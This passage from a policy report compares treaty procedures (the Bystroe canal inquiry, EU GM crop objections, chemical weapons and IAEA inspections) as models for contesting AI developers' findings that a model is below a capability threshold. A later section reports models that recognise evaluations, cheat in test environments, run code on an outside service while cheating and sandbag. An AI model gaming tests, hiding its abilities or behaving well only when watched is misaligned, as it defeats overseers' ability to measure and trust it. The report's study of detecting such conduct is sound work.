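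Dredging stopped in June 2005 and resumed on 4 November 2006, less than four months after the experts' report, according to *Work resumes on Bystroe Canal* (2006) by the ICPDR, the international commission that protects the Danube. In October, Ukraine had completed the environmental approval of the second phase, using documents that denied any significant cross-border harm. Romania sent five diplomatic notes asking to take part, but Ukraine did not formally notify Romania until April 2007. Ukraine celebrated the canal's opening the next month and told UNECE that it was still studying the inquiry commission's opinion.

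The Implementation Committee replied that an inquiry's opinion is a matter of fact, takes effect immediately and cannot be challenged. But on 28 December 2007, while the Committee was completing its findings, Ukraine approved the second phase. The Committee learned of this only in February, after it had finished its report on the assumption that Ukraine had made no such decision.

In May 2008 the Convention's member states declared Ukraine in breach and voted for a formal caution, to take effect on 31 October unless Ukraine stopped work and repealed its decision. The Ukrainian delegation promised a repeal, but the caution took effect and full-scale work began in 2010. *International Courts versus Compliance Mechanisms* (2024) notes that the caution was still in force in 2021, and that Ukraine finished the project before the proceedings ended. It also credits the long pressure from treaty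 bodies with one real success, a reform of Ukraine's environmental assessment law.

The two governments signed an agreement on applying the Convention in November 2022, according to the Ukrainian legal group Environment-People-Law. But the Danube became more valuable when Russia blocked Ukrainian grain exports through the Black Sea, and in 2023 Ukraine consulted its public about rebuilding the waterway. The canal returned to the Romanian news in August 2026. Bejan (2026), in *Canalul ucrainean Bâstroe, un vechi subiect tensionat între România și Ucraina*, points out that Romania has altered the delta too, with works since the 19th century that have cut the share of the flow carried by the northern Chilia branch, which feeds the Bystroe, from 60% to 40%.

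### What the Bystroe rulings would mean for AI

The Implementation Committee decided that the commission's opinion did not apply retroactively. Ukraine was therefore not in clear breach when it approved and dug the first phase, because it assumed at the time that significant harm was unlikely. Under the same rule, an AI company that sincerely but wrongly found its model below a threshold would have done nothing wrong until a commission contradicted it. The rule is fair to companies that make honest mistakes, but it gives companies little reason to look hard for evidence against their own findings.

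The Convention also did not make clear whether work must stop during an inquiry. The Committee reasoned from the treaty's purpose that Ukraine should have suspended the project as soon as Romania asked for the inquiry. It reached this view in 2008, long after the first phase was finished.

The Committee also held that even a low likelihood of significant harm requires notification. This would help affected states, because a government must notify its neighbours unless it can exclude such harm. OpenAI reasoned similarly in August 2026, when it announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber abilities in GPT-6 Astra. Its finding that Astra was below the Critical threshold in biology might not pass the Committee's test, because OpenAI describes its evaluations as a lower bound on what the model can do.

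### Why states rarely ask for an inquiry

Bystroe was the first inquiry under the Convention, and states have hardly used the procedure since. The rules suggest several reasons. A state must pay half the cost of an inquiry, and winning entitles it only to consultations. While it waits for the opinion, it cannot pursue a complaint at the Implementation Committee, whose work the Convention's common budget largely funds. Romania waited almost two years for the inquiry's opinion and then had to file a new complaint to enforce it.

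A government planning a project can also easily avoid the procedure. Only a state that has not been notified can ask for an inquiry, so the government can notify its neighbour, listen to the objections and build anyway. The procedure may still work even if it is rarely used, because the prospect of an inquiry gives governments a reason to notify. Nobody can tell from the number of inquiries how often governments notify for this reason.

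The member states modestly revised the inquiry procedure after Bystroe. In November 2007 they asked for changes to "improve the effectiveness of the inquiry procedure, rather than strengthen it" (UNECE 2007). The 2008 decision offered commissions help from the secretariat and an advance of up to $20,000, which the two governments must repay before the commission decides. Under the decision, the two-month deadline also starts only once all three experts are in place. These changes might have started the Bystroe inquiry sooner, but they would not have stopped the dredging.

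### Objections to genetically modified crops

A company that wants to sell GM seed in the EU applies to one member state's authority. That authority's approval can cover the whole EU, so the European Union's *Directive 2001/18/EC* (2001) gives the other states a chance to object beforehand. The directive covers uses other than food and feed, mainly cultivation. The procedure runs as follows:

1. The national authority assesses the crop, normally within 90 days.
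2. The European Commission circulates a favourable report to the other states, which have 60 days to ask questions, comment or lodge reasoned objections.
3. The authorities and the Commission have until day 105 to settle their differences.
4. If an objection remains, the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) gives a scientific opinion.
5. The member states vote on a draft decision. Approving or rejecting it takes a qualified majority, a large majority weighted roughly by population. If they reach neither, the decision returns to the Commission.

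After an objection, the directive allows 120 days for a decision, excluding up to 90 days spent waiting for the scientific opinion. The whole procedure should take about 14 months, plus any time for the governments' vote and the company's answers to questions. The crop stays off the market throughout, which is the directive's main advantage over Espoo.

In practice, states objected to nearly every application to grow a GM crop, and the procedure meant for exceptional disagreements became routine. The EU approved no GM products between October 1998 and May 2004. After that, the member states almost never reached a qualified majority for or against a product. The Commission usually followed EFSA's advice and approved imports, so objections to imports mostly caused delay.

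Objections had a much larger effect on cultivation. In the directive's first 14 years the EU approved one new crop for growing, the Amflora potato, and in 2013 a court annulled that approval because the Commission had mishandled the procedure. Two companies applied through Spain in 2001 to grow an insect-resistant maize called 1507. EFSA gave its first favourable opinion of the maize in 2005, but the governments did not vote on it in the Council until February 2014. Nineteen opposed it, five supported it and four abstained. The opponents lacked the qualified majority needed to reject it, so the decision fell to the Commission, which did not approve the maize. Another round of votes in 2017 was also inconclusive.

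States could also ban an approved crop if new information, or a reexamination of existing information, changed the assessment of its risks. Several did, according to EUR-Lex. EFSA repeatedly found that the evidence did not justify these bans. In March 2009, however, 22 of the 27 governments voted against making Austria and Hungary lift their bans on MON810 maize.

Critics say the objections were no longer based on evidence. The Commission acknowledged in 2015 that the reasons governments gave for their votes were sometimes scientific but mostly reflected public debate at home. Under the rules, a government whose voters disliked GM farming could lodge only a reasoned objection about risk, so it had an incentive to present a political view as a scientific one.

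Routine objections also make mistakes harder to find. Suppose 5 of every 100 safety findings are wrong. If governments object to all 100, a contested finding is only 5% likely to be wrong. If they object to just 20, including 4 of the 5 mistakes, the likelihood rises to 20%.

But some of the scientific worries were reasonable. In 2011 EFSA itself advised measures to protect sensitive butterflies and moths from the pollen of 1507 maize. Critics on the other side of the debate argue that the EU system paid too little attention to uncertainty and disagreement among scientists. If they are right, governments kept objecting partly because EFSA's opinions had not answered their objections.

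In 2015 the EU created a separate procedure for political objections. According to Parltrack, a government has 45 days after the assessment report circulates to ask that a crop's approval exclude its territory. The company has 30 days to reply, and silence counts as agreement. A government can also ban an approved crop later, for reasons such as land use or farm policy. Seventeen states and four regions opted out in the first year. This was a sensible fix, because a government no longer had to dispute EFSA's science to keep a crop out of its fields. A similar opt-out would do less for AI, since a model can harm a country that has banned it.

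The directive also limits each approval to ten years. Applied Microbiology International explains that renewal lets authorities consider monitoring results and new evidence, and describes a proposal to make approvals of modified micro-organisms permanent. Under that proposal, authorities could still act on new information, but nobody would have to look for it on a fixed date.

### The two procedures compared

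| | Espoo inquiry | EU objection |
|---|---|---|
| When a state can use it | When it has received no notification | Within 60 days of receiving a favourable report |
| Time the rules allow | About 10 months at most | About 14 months, plus the vote and any wait for the company |
| A contested case | Bystroe: 23 months | Maize 1507: more than 12 years before the Council vote |
| Cost to the objecting state | Normally half of the inquiry's expenses | Its own staff's time |
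| Experts | Three, appointed for the case | EFSA's standing panel |
| Force of the result | The finding is final, but leads only to consultations | The decision binds every state, whatever the experts advised |
| During the dispute | No clear duty to stop | The crop stays off the market |

The Espoo procedure is better at producing an answer. It puts one factual question to three people, and a unanimous finding is hard to dismiss because the losing government chose one of them. The EU procedure gives the objecting state a much stronger position, because the company needs a decision before it can sell anything. Espoo's cost probably deters some justified requests. Objections under the EU procedure were easy to make, which encouraged unjustified ones, and governments could ignore EFSA's answer at the final vote without consequence.

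### What an AI inquiry commission would need

The question put to a commission on AI would have to specify the version of the model, the tools available to it and the text of the threshold on the day of the finding. Following the Bystroe ruling, the commission should decide whether the evidence excludes the possibility that the model has reached the threshold. If the commission had to be convinced that the model had reached it, weak testing would again favour the company.

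The developer's home state would also have to take part. The United States signed the Espoo Convention in 1991 but never ratified it. Russia set a partial precedent for cooperating without ratification. UNECE's *Report of the Working Group on Environmental Impact Assessment* (2007) records that Russia, which had also only signed, agreed to act as a planning state for a gas pipeline to Germany as far as its own law allowed. That was voluntary, and Russia could decide how far to go.

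At the same meeting, the pipeline's developer, NordStream, gave a presentation, and the governments then asked its representative to leave because a private company did not qualify as an observer. An inquiry into an AI model could not exclude the developer in this way, because the developer holds the model and the test records. The home state would need a law compelling the developer to hand them over. The state would also have to give up some of the protection in Article 2(8) of the Espoo Convention, which leaves national laws on commercial secrets and national security in force. Otherwise, it could cite those laws to withhold the results in dispute.

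The Espoo Convention's definition of cross-border harm excludes effects "exclusively of a global nature". A company's lawyers might argue that this exclusion covers the risk of an engineered pandemic, so an AI treaty should drop the exclusion.

The rules on appointing experts and funding inquiries would need changes too. If Kenya, Indonesia and Chile all contested one finding, they would have to agree on a single expert or risk a commission too large to work quickly. Espoo's strict independence rules apply only to the president, but recent paid work for the developer should disqualify any member. The money should be in place before the case begins, because tests of a frontier model could cost far more than the $20,000 that the Espoo fund can advance, and a developer or its government should not be able to stop an inquiry by paying late.

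Finally, the treaty would have to attach consequences to the commission's finding. If the commission found that nobody could rule out that the model had reached the threshold, the company should have to apply that threshold's safeguards. If the treaty required only consultations, Kenya would be in the position Romania was in in 2006, with a unanimous report while the work continued.

### What an objection procedure for AI would need

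The EU's method depends on other states seeing the assessment before the product goes on sale. OpenAI published its findings on Astra on the day of release, so a company would have to circulate them earlier. A 60-day window would be a long delay at the present pace, since OpenAI released Astra 27 days after announcing that it could not rule out Critical cyber abilities. Companies might more readily accept a window of two or three weeks, but only a state with its own experts could use it well, so smaller states would probably need a shared technical office.

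A state would also need to belong to the system to object. Kenya, for example, has no right to object to a crop under the EU directive because it is not an EU member. A group of states could agree to share assessments and objections, but this would delay a release only in countries whose law required companies to wait.

Each objection should state whether it disputes the evidence or the threshold. A state that disputes the evidence should identify the step it doubts and, if possible, a test that would resolve the dispute. The experts should then answer that point in writing, so that governments cannot repeat an objection without addressing the reply. A state that considers the threshold too high should have a separate way to seek a lower one, because experts cannot tell it how much risk to accept. Rules against groundless complaints could also discourage well-founded ones.

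The procedure would also need a default for when governments cannot agree. The EU returns deadlocked decisions to the Commission, which has sometimes left them undecided for years. If a state contests a finding that a model is below the threshold, it would be safer to treat the model as above it until the experts have answered every serious scientific objection. But governments could abuse that default if they were allowed to maintain an objection after the experts had rejected it, so the dispute would have to end with the experts' answer rather than a vote by governments.

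A finding of no significant risk should last much less than ten years, because users can connect a model to new tools within months. It should expire earlier if the developer makes a major change.

States could use the two procedures together. Other states could object to findings during a short period before release, and an inquiry commission could then examine in depth the few they seriously doubt. Most models would be delayed only briefly, and the objecting states would not have to pay for an inquiry into every finding.

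## Asking for an inspection of the model or the site

An inquiry commission works mainly from what the two governments give it. A state that doubts those records would want inspectors to examine the model or the site. The closest precedent is the challenge inspection, which a state can request on another's territory if it suspects a breach. The Chemical Weapons Convention has allowed these since 1997, but no government has ever requested one. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) demanded something similar from North Korea in 1993, and North Korea refused. Proposals for AI borrow from both, but most of them would send inspectors to look for computer chips, which would not show an affected state whether a below-threshold finding is correct.

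### From request to report

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) checks that the 193 member states of the Chemical Weapons Convention comply with it. Suppose Kenya suspects that a factory in another member state is making nerve agent. Under *Article IX*, Kenya should if possible first ask that government for an explanation, which is due within ten days. But it may request an inspection of any place under the other state's control without asking first.

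Kenya would send its request to the OPCW's Director-General and Executive Council at the same time, with the information behind its suspicion. The Council then has 12 hours to stop the inspection. To do so, three-quarters of all its members (31 of 41) must agree that the request is frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the Convention. Neither Kenya nor the accused state may take part in the decision. If the Council does nothing, the inspection goes ahead, which gives a small state unusual power. At the World Bank, by contrast, an investigation cannot start until the board authorises it.

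The accused government gets at least 12 hours' notice before the inspectors reach the country. It must let them in, but it can limit what they see under rules known as managed access. It can remove sensitive papers, cover equipment, log off computers or have the inspectors pick a sample of rooms instead of searching them all. It must then make every reasonable effort to show in some other way that it is complying. While the two sides negotiate, the government can keep the inspectors at the edge of the site for up to 108 hours after they arrive in the country, though they may watch the exits. The inspection can last another 84 hours.

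Kenya could ask to send an observer. The other government may refuse, but the final report must record the refusal. The report, which goes to every member state, gives the facts and assesses how well the government cooperated. The Council then considers whether anyone broke the Convention and whether Kenya abused its right to request an inspection. If Kenya did, the Council may consider charging it some of the cost.

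Managed access would suit AI companies well. A dispute over a below-threshold finding seldom depends on training methods, so a developer could show inspectors how a model performed without revealing how it trained the model.

### Why no government has asked

The lack of inspection requests cannot be entirely due to states obeying the Convention for fear of inspection, because governments have accused each other of breaking it many times. In 2021, after the Russian opposition politician Alexei Navalny was poisoned with a nerve agent, 45 governments used the Convention's first step and put formal questions to Russia. Russia replied with questions of its own, and none of the 45 requested an inspection.

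The fear of finding nothing probably better explains why states hold back from requesting inspections. A government that wants to hide a small laboratory has several days to clean it, and a report that found no violation would help the guilty state and embarrass the accuser. The accuser must also reveal some of its evidence, which may have come from spies, and may face a retaliatory request.

Governments have also had less confrontational options. The OPCW sent fact-finding missions to Syria from 2014 without any state requesting a challenge inspection. After the 2018 nerve agent attack in Salisbury, Britain invited the OPCW to take samples on its territory.

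Syria is still the hardest case to explain. On 14 April 2018 the United States, Britain and France bombed Syrian sites in response to a chemical attack on the town of Douma a week earlier. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that they should have requested an inspection instead. Syria and its ally Russia would have struggled to find the 31 votes needed to stop one. But Syria, in the middle of a war, could have stalled the inspectors at the gate, and the three governments wanted to punish the attack as well as establish facts.

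If fear of a clean result has deterred governments from requesting inspections, it could deter them even more in AI. If a model scored low again in front of inspectors, the company would have stronger evidence for its finding, even if the tests were poor. And the longer a procedure goes unused, the more a first request looks like an extraordinary accusation. An AI inspectorate could reduce that problem by examining a few randomly chosen findings each year, so that an inspection did not imply guilt. The OPCW already inspects declared chemical plants routinely and has carried out thousands of these inspections.

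### North Korea's refusal in 1993

In 1992 North Korea told the IAEA that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium in one operation in 1990. The agency's inspectors took samples at the Yongbyon nuclear complex, and their analysis pointed to several operations over several years. American satellite pictures also showed two undeclared sites that seemed to hold nuclear waste. Inspectors could have used the waste to work out how much plutonium North Korea had made.

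On 9 February 1993 the IAEA asked North Korea for a special inspection of the two sites. The agency's standard agreements allow this when routine inspections and the state's own explanations are not enough. Because the agency makes the request, no government has to make the accusation, although in this case the agency relied partly on American intelligence. North Korea refused, saying the sites were military. The IAEA's Board of Governors looked at the satellite pictures and gave North Korea a month to comply.

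On 12 March North Korea announced instead that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the basis for the inspections. The Board found North Korea in breach on 1 April and referred the matter to the UN Security Council. In May the Council, with China and Pakistan abstaining, called on North Korea to let the inspectors in but imposed no penalty.

North Korea suspended its withdrawal from the treaty a day before it would have taken effect, and in 1994 it agreed with the United States to freeze its plutonium programme. That deal put off the inspection of the waste sites, and the inspection never took place. North Korea left the treaty in 2003 and tested a nuclear weapon in 2006.

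The agency detected North Korea's false declaration by comparing it with samples the agency had taken itself. An AI inspectorate would also need measurements that did not come from the developer, or it would have little reason to suspect the developer's records. But once North Korea refused an inspection, enforcement depended on the Security Council. The United States and China host most of the leading AI developers and each have a veto on the Council, so a referral over one of their companies would probably achieve nothing.

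### Who could order an inspection under the AI proposals

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which campaigns against building superintelligence, wrote the most detailed proposal. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a draft treaty that would ban the largest training runs. Under Article XI, which covers disputes, a state with a concern notifies the other state, which must acknowledge it within 36 hours and provide an explanation within five days. If that does not settle the matter, the concerned state can take it to an Executive Council and ask for a challenge inspection under Article X.

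Any member state with credible information about dangerous AI activities may request an inspection. That information could come from a company's staff, since the draft protects whistleblowers and cancels confidentiality agreements that would silence them. Once the Council approves an inspection, the host government has 24 hours to open the site. Both the requesting and the inspected state must approve the inspectors, and no country has to accept more than 20 challenge inspections a year. If the Council finds a violation, it can demand extra monitoring, make a state give up hardware, call for sanctions or recommend stronger action, which could go as far as sabotage or military force.

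The Council would initially have two members, the United States and China, and both would have to approve each inspection. Scher and colleagues modelled their procedure on the Chemical Weapons Convention but reversed its default, under which an inspection goes ahead unless 31 states object. *Article X*, a version of the text on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, requires only a majority, which would differ from unanimity only if the Council had more than two members. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) still requires unanimous approval.

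| | Chemical Weapons Convention | IAEA special inspection, 1993 | 2025 draft treaty on superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who asks | Any member state | The agency | Any member state, or the Council itself |
| Who can stop it | 31 of 41 Council members | North Korea did, by refusing | The United States or China |
| Time to grant access | Up to 108 hours after the inspectors arrive | One month, set by the Board | 24 hours after approval |
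| After a breach | The Council can recommend measures to all members | The Board referred it to the Security Council | The Council can call for sanctions or stronger action |

The argument for the two vetoes is that no agreement would work without the two leading AI powers, and that neither would join one it could not control. That may be right for a treaty meant mainly to reassure the United States and China about each other. But the vetoes would serve Kenya or Indonesia poorly, because the state most likely to block their inspection request is the home of the company they suspect.

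Their request would probably also fall outside the treaty's scope. The draft limits training by the amount of computation, with a ban above 10²⁴ operations, and defines dangerous activities largely by those limits, so it does not cover a company's finding about biological risk. Article XIII comes closer because it lets the treaty's technical body test models trained within the limits, but the purpose of the tests is to decide whether the limits need changing. Member states might receive a summary of the results, but they would have no right to request a test or to use another country's model.

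Governments are still some way from adopting these ideas. In September 2026, American and Chinese officials discussed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that threaten national security (Lim and Kok, 2026, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*). Under such a system, each government would learn only what the other chose to disclose.

*US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a November paper with both Chinese and Western authors, considers how to turn broad goals for AI into concrete claims that somebody can check. It discusses approaches based on oversight, proof and infrastructure, and says that the mechanisms differ in maturity and need more testing. Concrete claims are useful for affected states too, because an inspector can check "this version failed these 40 tasks with these tools" but not "this model is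 not dangerous".

Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, takes 24 tools that the IAEA uses to judge nuclear programmes and looks for an AI equivalent of each. The study asks how hard each would be technically, whether it needs several governments, who would want it and how soon it could start. It works through three examples:

- A public database of news, research papers, leaks and company statements about AI, like one that IAEA analysts keep on nuclear programmes. Krawec rates its feasibility high, because researchers could build it without anyone's permission.
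- Voluntary reports by developers on matters such as misuse and the results of attempts to break their models' safeguards. This gets a medium rating, since companies would have to agree.
- A compulsory, confidential list of all the hardware in a data centre, which gets a low rating because no body has the power to demand it.

Krawec argues that the IAEA's strength is comparing what states declare with what inspectors measure and what outsiders publish. The public database would help an affected state make some of these comparisons. For instance, the state could notice that a university had got a model to do something its developer had reported it could not do. But the two easier tools rely on information that is public or that companies volunteer, and an affected state most needs the records that companies keep private.

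### Why counting chips is not enough

Most proposals for verifying AI agreements concentrate on chips and data centres, because frontier training needs thousands of specialised chips, which a few companies make and which use a lot of electricity. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) concludes that governments could verify many agreements without speculative technology, though some would need major investment, and that rules for data centres are among the more promising. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) says that governments might ideally approve a developer's whole argument that a system is safe, but that the science is too undeveloped for this, so it uses limits on training computation as a proxy.

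Arms control negotiators have previously settled for what was easiest to check. According to an article in War on the Rocks, nuclear negotiators in 1963 failed to agree on a complete test ban. Their treaty left out underground tests, the ones that needed intrusive inspections. Below-threshold findings could similarly go uninspected if governments agree to monitor data centres but not the models themselves.

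A chip count can show roughly how much training a country could do, but not what a particular model can do. The same chips can also train more capable models over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, matching a model that takes 10²⁴ operations to train today would take about a ninth as many in two years. They would prefer to limit abilities directly, but nobody can confidently predict what a model will do before training it.

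That obstacle matters much less in a dispute over a below-threshold finding, because the model already exists and somebody has tested it. The inspector also does not need to search a site the size of a power station, because the evidence is mostly in files, which a company could show in a secure room. But files are easier to alter than a contaminated factory floor, and watching the gates would not stop anyone from deleting them remotely. The company would therefore need to keep tamper-evident records from the day of the first test.

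### What an inspector would examine

The inspector would first read the full log of each test attempt as well as the final score. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has described a hacking test that was set up wrongly, so that no model could have solved it. While trying to cheat, the model ran code on an outside service, which set off a security alert. A reader who saw only the final score might take the failure as a sign of limited ability, but the log would show that the test was broken. The inspector should also see the attempts that the company left out of its published results.

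The inspector would next have to establish which model the company tested. A computer can reduce a model's weights to a short code, called a hash, that changes if anybody alters a single number. If the hash from the test records matches the hash of the model that customers use, the weights are the same. The inspector would still have to check the tools, instructions and computing time the model had, since each can affect its score. Scher and colleagues note that a new way of prompting an old model could make it perform much better on a critical test.

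How hard the testers tried is more difficult to judge. The inspector would look at how many attempts they made, how long each one lasted, whether they used a version of the model that does not refuse dangerous requests, and whether experts helped it. The number of attempts matters because a model that fails a task 20 times out of 20 could still have a true success rate as high as 14%, at the usual 95% confidence level. At that rate, an attacker who also tried 20 times would very likely succeed at least once. To show that the success rate is below 1%, the testers would need about 300 failures in a row.

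Finally, the inspector would rerun a random sample of the tests, which would keep the job small and still deter cheating. Suppose a finding rests on 100 results and the company misreported five of them. An inspector who repeated 20 of the tests would have a 68% chance of including at least one of the five. The inspector should also bring some tests that the company has never seen, in case the model was trained on the old ones.

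A repeat run does not have to expose the company's secrets. An article in Lawfare describes cryptographic methods that let one party run an agreed program on its private data and prove to another that it ran the right program and reported the true result. In principle, a developer could use them to prove that a particular model got a particular score without handing over the model. These methods would address dishonesty by the developer but would not correct a badly chosen test.

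Some findings also rest on little that an inspector could rerun. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a commentary on two of Anthropic's models, complains that the company's checks for its higher thresholds on weapons and autonomy have drifted from formal tests towards "what are largely vibe checks", because the models keep getting top marks on the formal tests. Anthropic adds trials with human users and attacks by its own experts. An inspector cannot rerun an expert's judgment like a formal test, but could interview the experts separately, ask what result would have changed their minds and find out whether any of them had disagreed.

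### Models that recognise a test

A fresh run shows how a model behaves under test, and frontier models increasingly notice when they are being tested. In one pre-release evaluation, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on findings AISI published in December 2026.

That figure is easy to misuse because it comes from a pre-release version of one model and counts the cases in which the model considered the possibility, not those in which it behaved differently. It also comes from an alignment test. AISI's *Investigating models for misalignment* explains that a capability test measures what a model can do, while an alignment test has to find out whether it will misbehave. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026), for example, models played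 a research assistant inside an AI company, and the testers watched whether they would sabotage safety research. A model that suspects this kind of test can mislead the testers by behaving well, whereas in a capability test it would have to do badly on purpose (known as sandbagging).

There is good evidence that awareness of a test can change how a model behaves. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) put Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in an environment that tempted it to cheat. The model took the forbidden shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line saying the environment was part of a benchmark. The same line made little difference for the previous version (57% and 53%). The author calls the work very tentative, and it covers only one environment.

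Anthropic's own audits of Mythos 5.2 found that awareness of a test appeared to shape a real choice in 43% of transcripts, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the company hardly estimated how large the effect was, or even whether it made the model look better or worse. The complaint is fair, and an inspector would need that information too.

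Evidence that models hide abilities without being told to is much weaker. CMS's *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026), a law firm's January summary of an AISI report, says that models could sometimes sandbag when told to, but that there was not yet evidence that they did so spontaneously. Models have become much more capable since then, so an inspector should not rely heavily on that finding. A developer could also train a model to do badly on particular tests, and the resulting low scores would look just like genuine ones.

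Sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms, is difficult to detect. In December 2025 AISI published the results of a game that tested ten detection methods. One team trained some models to underperform, and another team tried to identify them but could not do so reliably. Looking only at answers failed because a sandbagging model could convincingly imitate a weaker one. Extra training was better at recovering the hidden ability, sometimes after a single correct example. But it also improved some models that were not sandbagging, so a higher score after training did not prove that a model had been sandbagging.

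That last weakness matters less in a dispute over a threshold, because the inspector wants to know what the model can do. If a little training pushes it over the threshold, an attacker who obtained the weights could do the same, whether or not the model was sandbagging. Inspectors should therefore have the right to train a copy of the model as well as run it. They could also disguise some tests as ordinary work and compare the scores with those from obvious tests. Reading the model's written reasoning for signs of sandbagging would help too, but AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several of the properties that make such monitoring possible are weakening.

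Training a copy of the model is far more intrusive than repeating a test, and developers would object that it could produce a more dangerous model. The training could be done on the developer's machines, using examples chosen by the inspectors. The developer could then delete the copy under the inspectors' supervision. If a developer allowed only ordinary test runs, the inspectors should give less weight to a low score.

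## Setting the rules on who may complain, what they must show and who decides

A right to inspect a model is useless to a state that cannot get a case opened or have it judged fairly. An AI procedure would need rules on who may complain, how much they must show, who has to produce the evidence, who reviews it and how to handle bad-faith complaints. Published proposals cover only some of these questions. Rules suggested below without a named source are inferred from the World Bank, WTO, Espoo and arms control precedents.

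### What published proposals settle

*A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has the most detailed rules. As in the version by Scher and colleagues, any member state may ask for a challenge inspection. A 15-member council, made up of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected states, approves inspections by majority vote, so no country has a veto. Kenya would need eight votes. If all five permanent members refused, it would need the support of eight of the ten elected states.

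The draft's articles on inspections and disputes do not specify who bears the burden of proof or how closely the council should examine the accused state's evidence. They also set no penalty for an abusive request. They require "credible information about dangerous AI activities" for an inspection but do not define "credible". These gaps are tolerable in a treaty that mainly limits chips and training runs, which inspectors can count, but they would cause far more trouble in a dispute over what a model can do.

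Other proposals call for a way to bring complaints. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) recommends dispute and arbitration procedures for governments, companies, researchers and the public, and cites the WTO as a model. New America's *Unlocking a Just AI Transition* also calls for a WTO-like body to hear claims and provide redress. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) grades countries partly on whether they have cross-border arrangements for resolving disputes.

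Some designs would give affected states no active role. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* describes inspections of whole laboratories that the United States and China would offer each other. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes an international agency to monitor national AI rules, with access to advanced chips only for countries that comply. This would give many governments a reason to cooperate but put the least pressure on the United States, whose companies design most of the chips.

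### Who may complain

The World Bank takes complaints from people in the country that borrowed the money. An AI procedure could copy this territorial test in two ways, and both would shut out affected states. If the relevant territory is where the developer builds and tests the model, states without a developer could never complain. If it is wherever the company sells the model, a country that banned the model to protect itself would lose its standing, even though attackers abroad could still use the model against it.

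Three other rules are more promising:

| Who may file | In favour | Against |
|---|---|---|
| Any member state | Small states need nobody's permission, as at the WTO | Rivals may file for commercial or political reasons |
| A state that shows a specific exposure | Reviewers get concrete facts, such as which hospitals run vulnerable software | Proof is expensive and tells attackers where the state is weak |
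| A group of states | Members share the cost, and a joint complaint looks less like a private quarrel | Agreement takes time, and a powerful country can press members to drop out |

An exposure test also works badly for pandemics. An engineered virus would endanger both Kenya and Indonesia, but neither could show that it was in more danger than other states.

Any member state should therefore be able to file alone. States could also file jointly, and a state with unusual exposure could ask for a faster hearing. *Advancing a Global Framework* would also let researchers and the public file. They often notice problems first, but a small body could not hear every complaint. A reasonable compromise would let anyone send evidence to the procedure's secretariat, which could open a case itself.

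The secretariat would need that power anyway, because states are reluctant to accuse powerful countries. *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, 2026) argues that formal challenge inspections go unused when a great power backs the violator. It proposes that unusual patterns of computing should trigger an inspection automatically, so that no government has to make an accusation.

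A wrong below-threshold finding leaves no unusual pattern of computing, so reviews of these findings would need different triggers. A review could open automatically if an accredited outside evaluator got a score above a cutoff that the developer's own tests had not reached, or if the developer changed a cutoff after seeing the results.

It would be a bad sign if reviewers spent more time arguing about who was complaining than about the model, or if only the developers' geopolitical rivals filed complaints. A low number of complaints would be harder to interpret, because it could mean that the findings were sound or that states were afraid to file them.

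### How much evidence should open a case

At the WTO, a complainant must eventually make a *prima facie* case, one strong enough to win if the other side has no effective answer. Few affected states could do that at the start of an AI dispute, because the developer holds the test records. A procedure could instead open a case whenever a state asked. That would be simple and fair to poor states, but it would overwhelm the reviewers and make an objection nearly meaningless, as happened with GM crops in the EU.

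A better rule would require a state to show a plausible doubt before opening a case. The state would have to give a specific reason why the finding might be wrong, checkable from public material or the state's own tests, and explain how the finding would change if the doubt were justified. For example, a state could point out that OpenAI used only tests of design to reach its biology finding on GPT-6 Astra. A general claim that companies tend to understate risks would not be enough, even if it is true.

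The entry condition would probably still be working if developers regularly ended cases within days by handing over one more document, though they should have published that document in the first place. Reviewers who kept asking complainants for test logs before opening a case would in effect be bringing back the *prima facie* requirement.

### A burden in two stages

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) contrasts two positions in the disagreement among researchers over who should have to prove what. Luca Righetti assumes that policymakers will have to show that a model is dangerous, and recommends tests whose results would persuade them, such as a controlled trial of whether a model helps non-experts make a bioweapon. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil would make developers provide "affirmative evidence of safety", as other high-risk industries must.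 They concede that developers can't yet explain how their systems reach conclusions, and would accept broader risk assessments instead.

A strict burden of proof on either the affected state or the developer would decide most cases in advance. The state cannot run a controlled trial on a model it does not have, and the developer cannot prove that a model is safe in every use. The UK AI Security Institute has said that evaluations cannot certify safety.

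A two-stage burden of proof would divide the work according to who holds the evidence. The affected state would first have to establish a plausible doubt. The determining body would then have to produce its records and show that they reasonably rule out the model having reached the threshold, though it would not have to show that the model was harmless.

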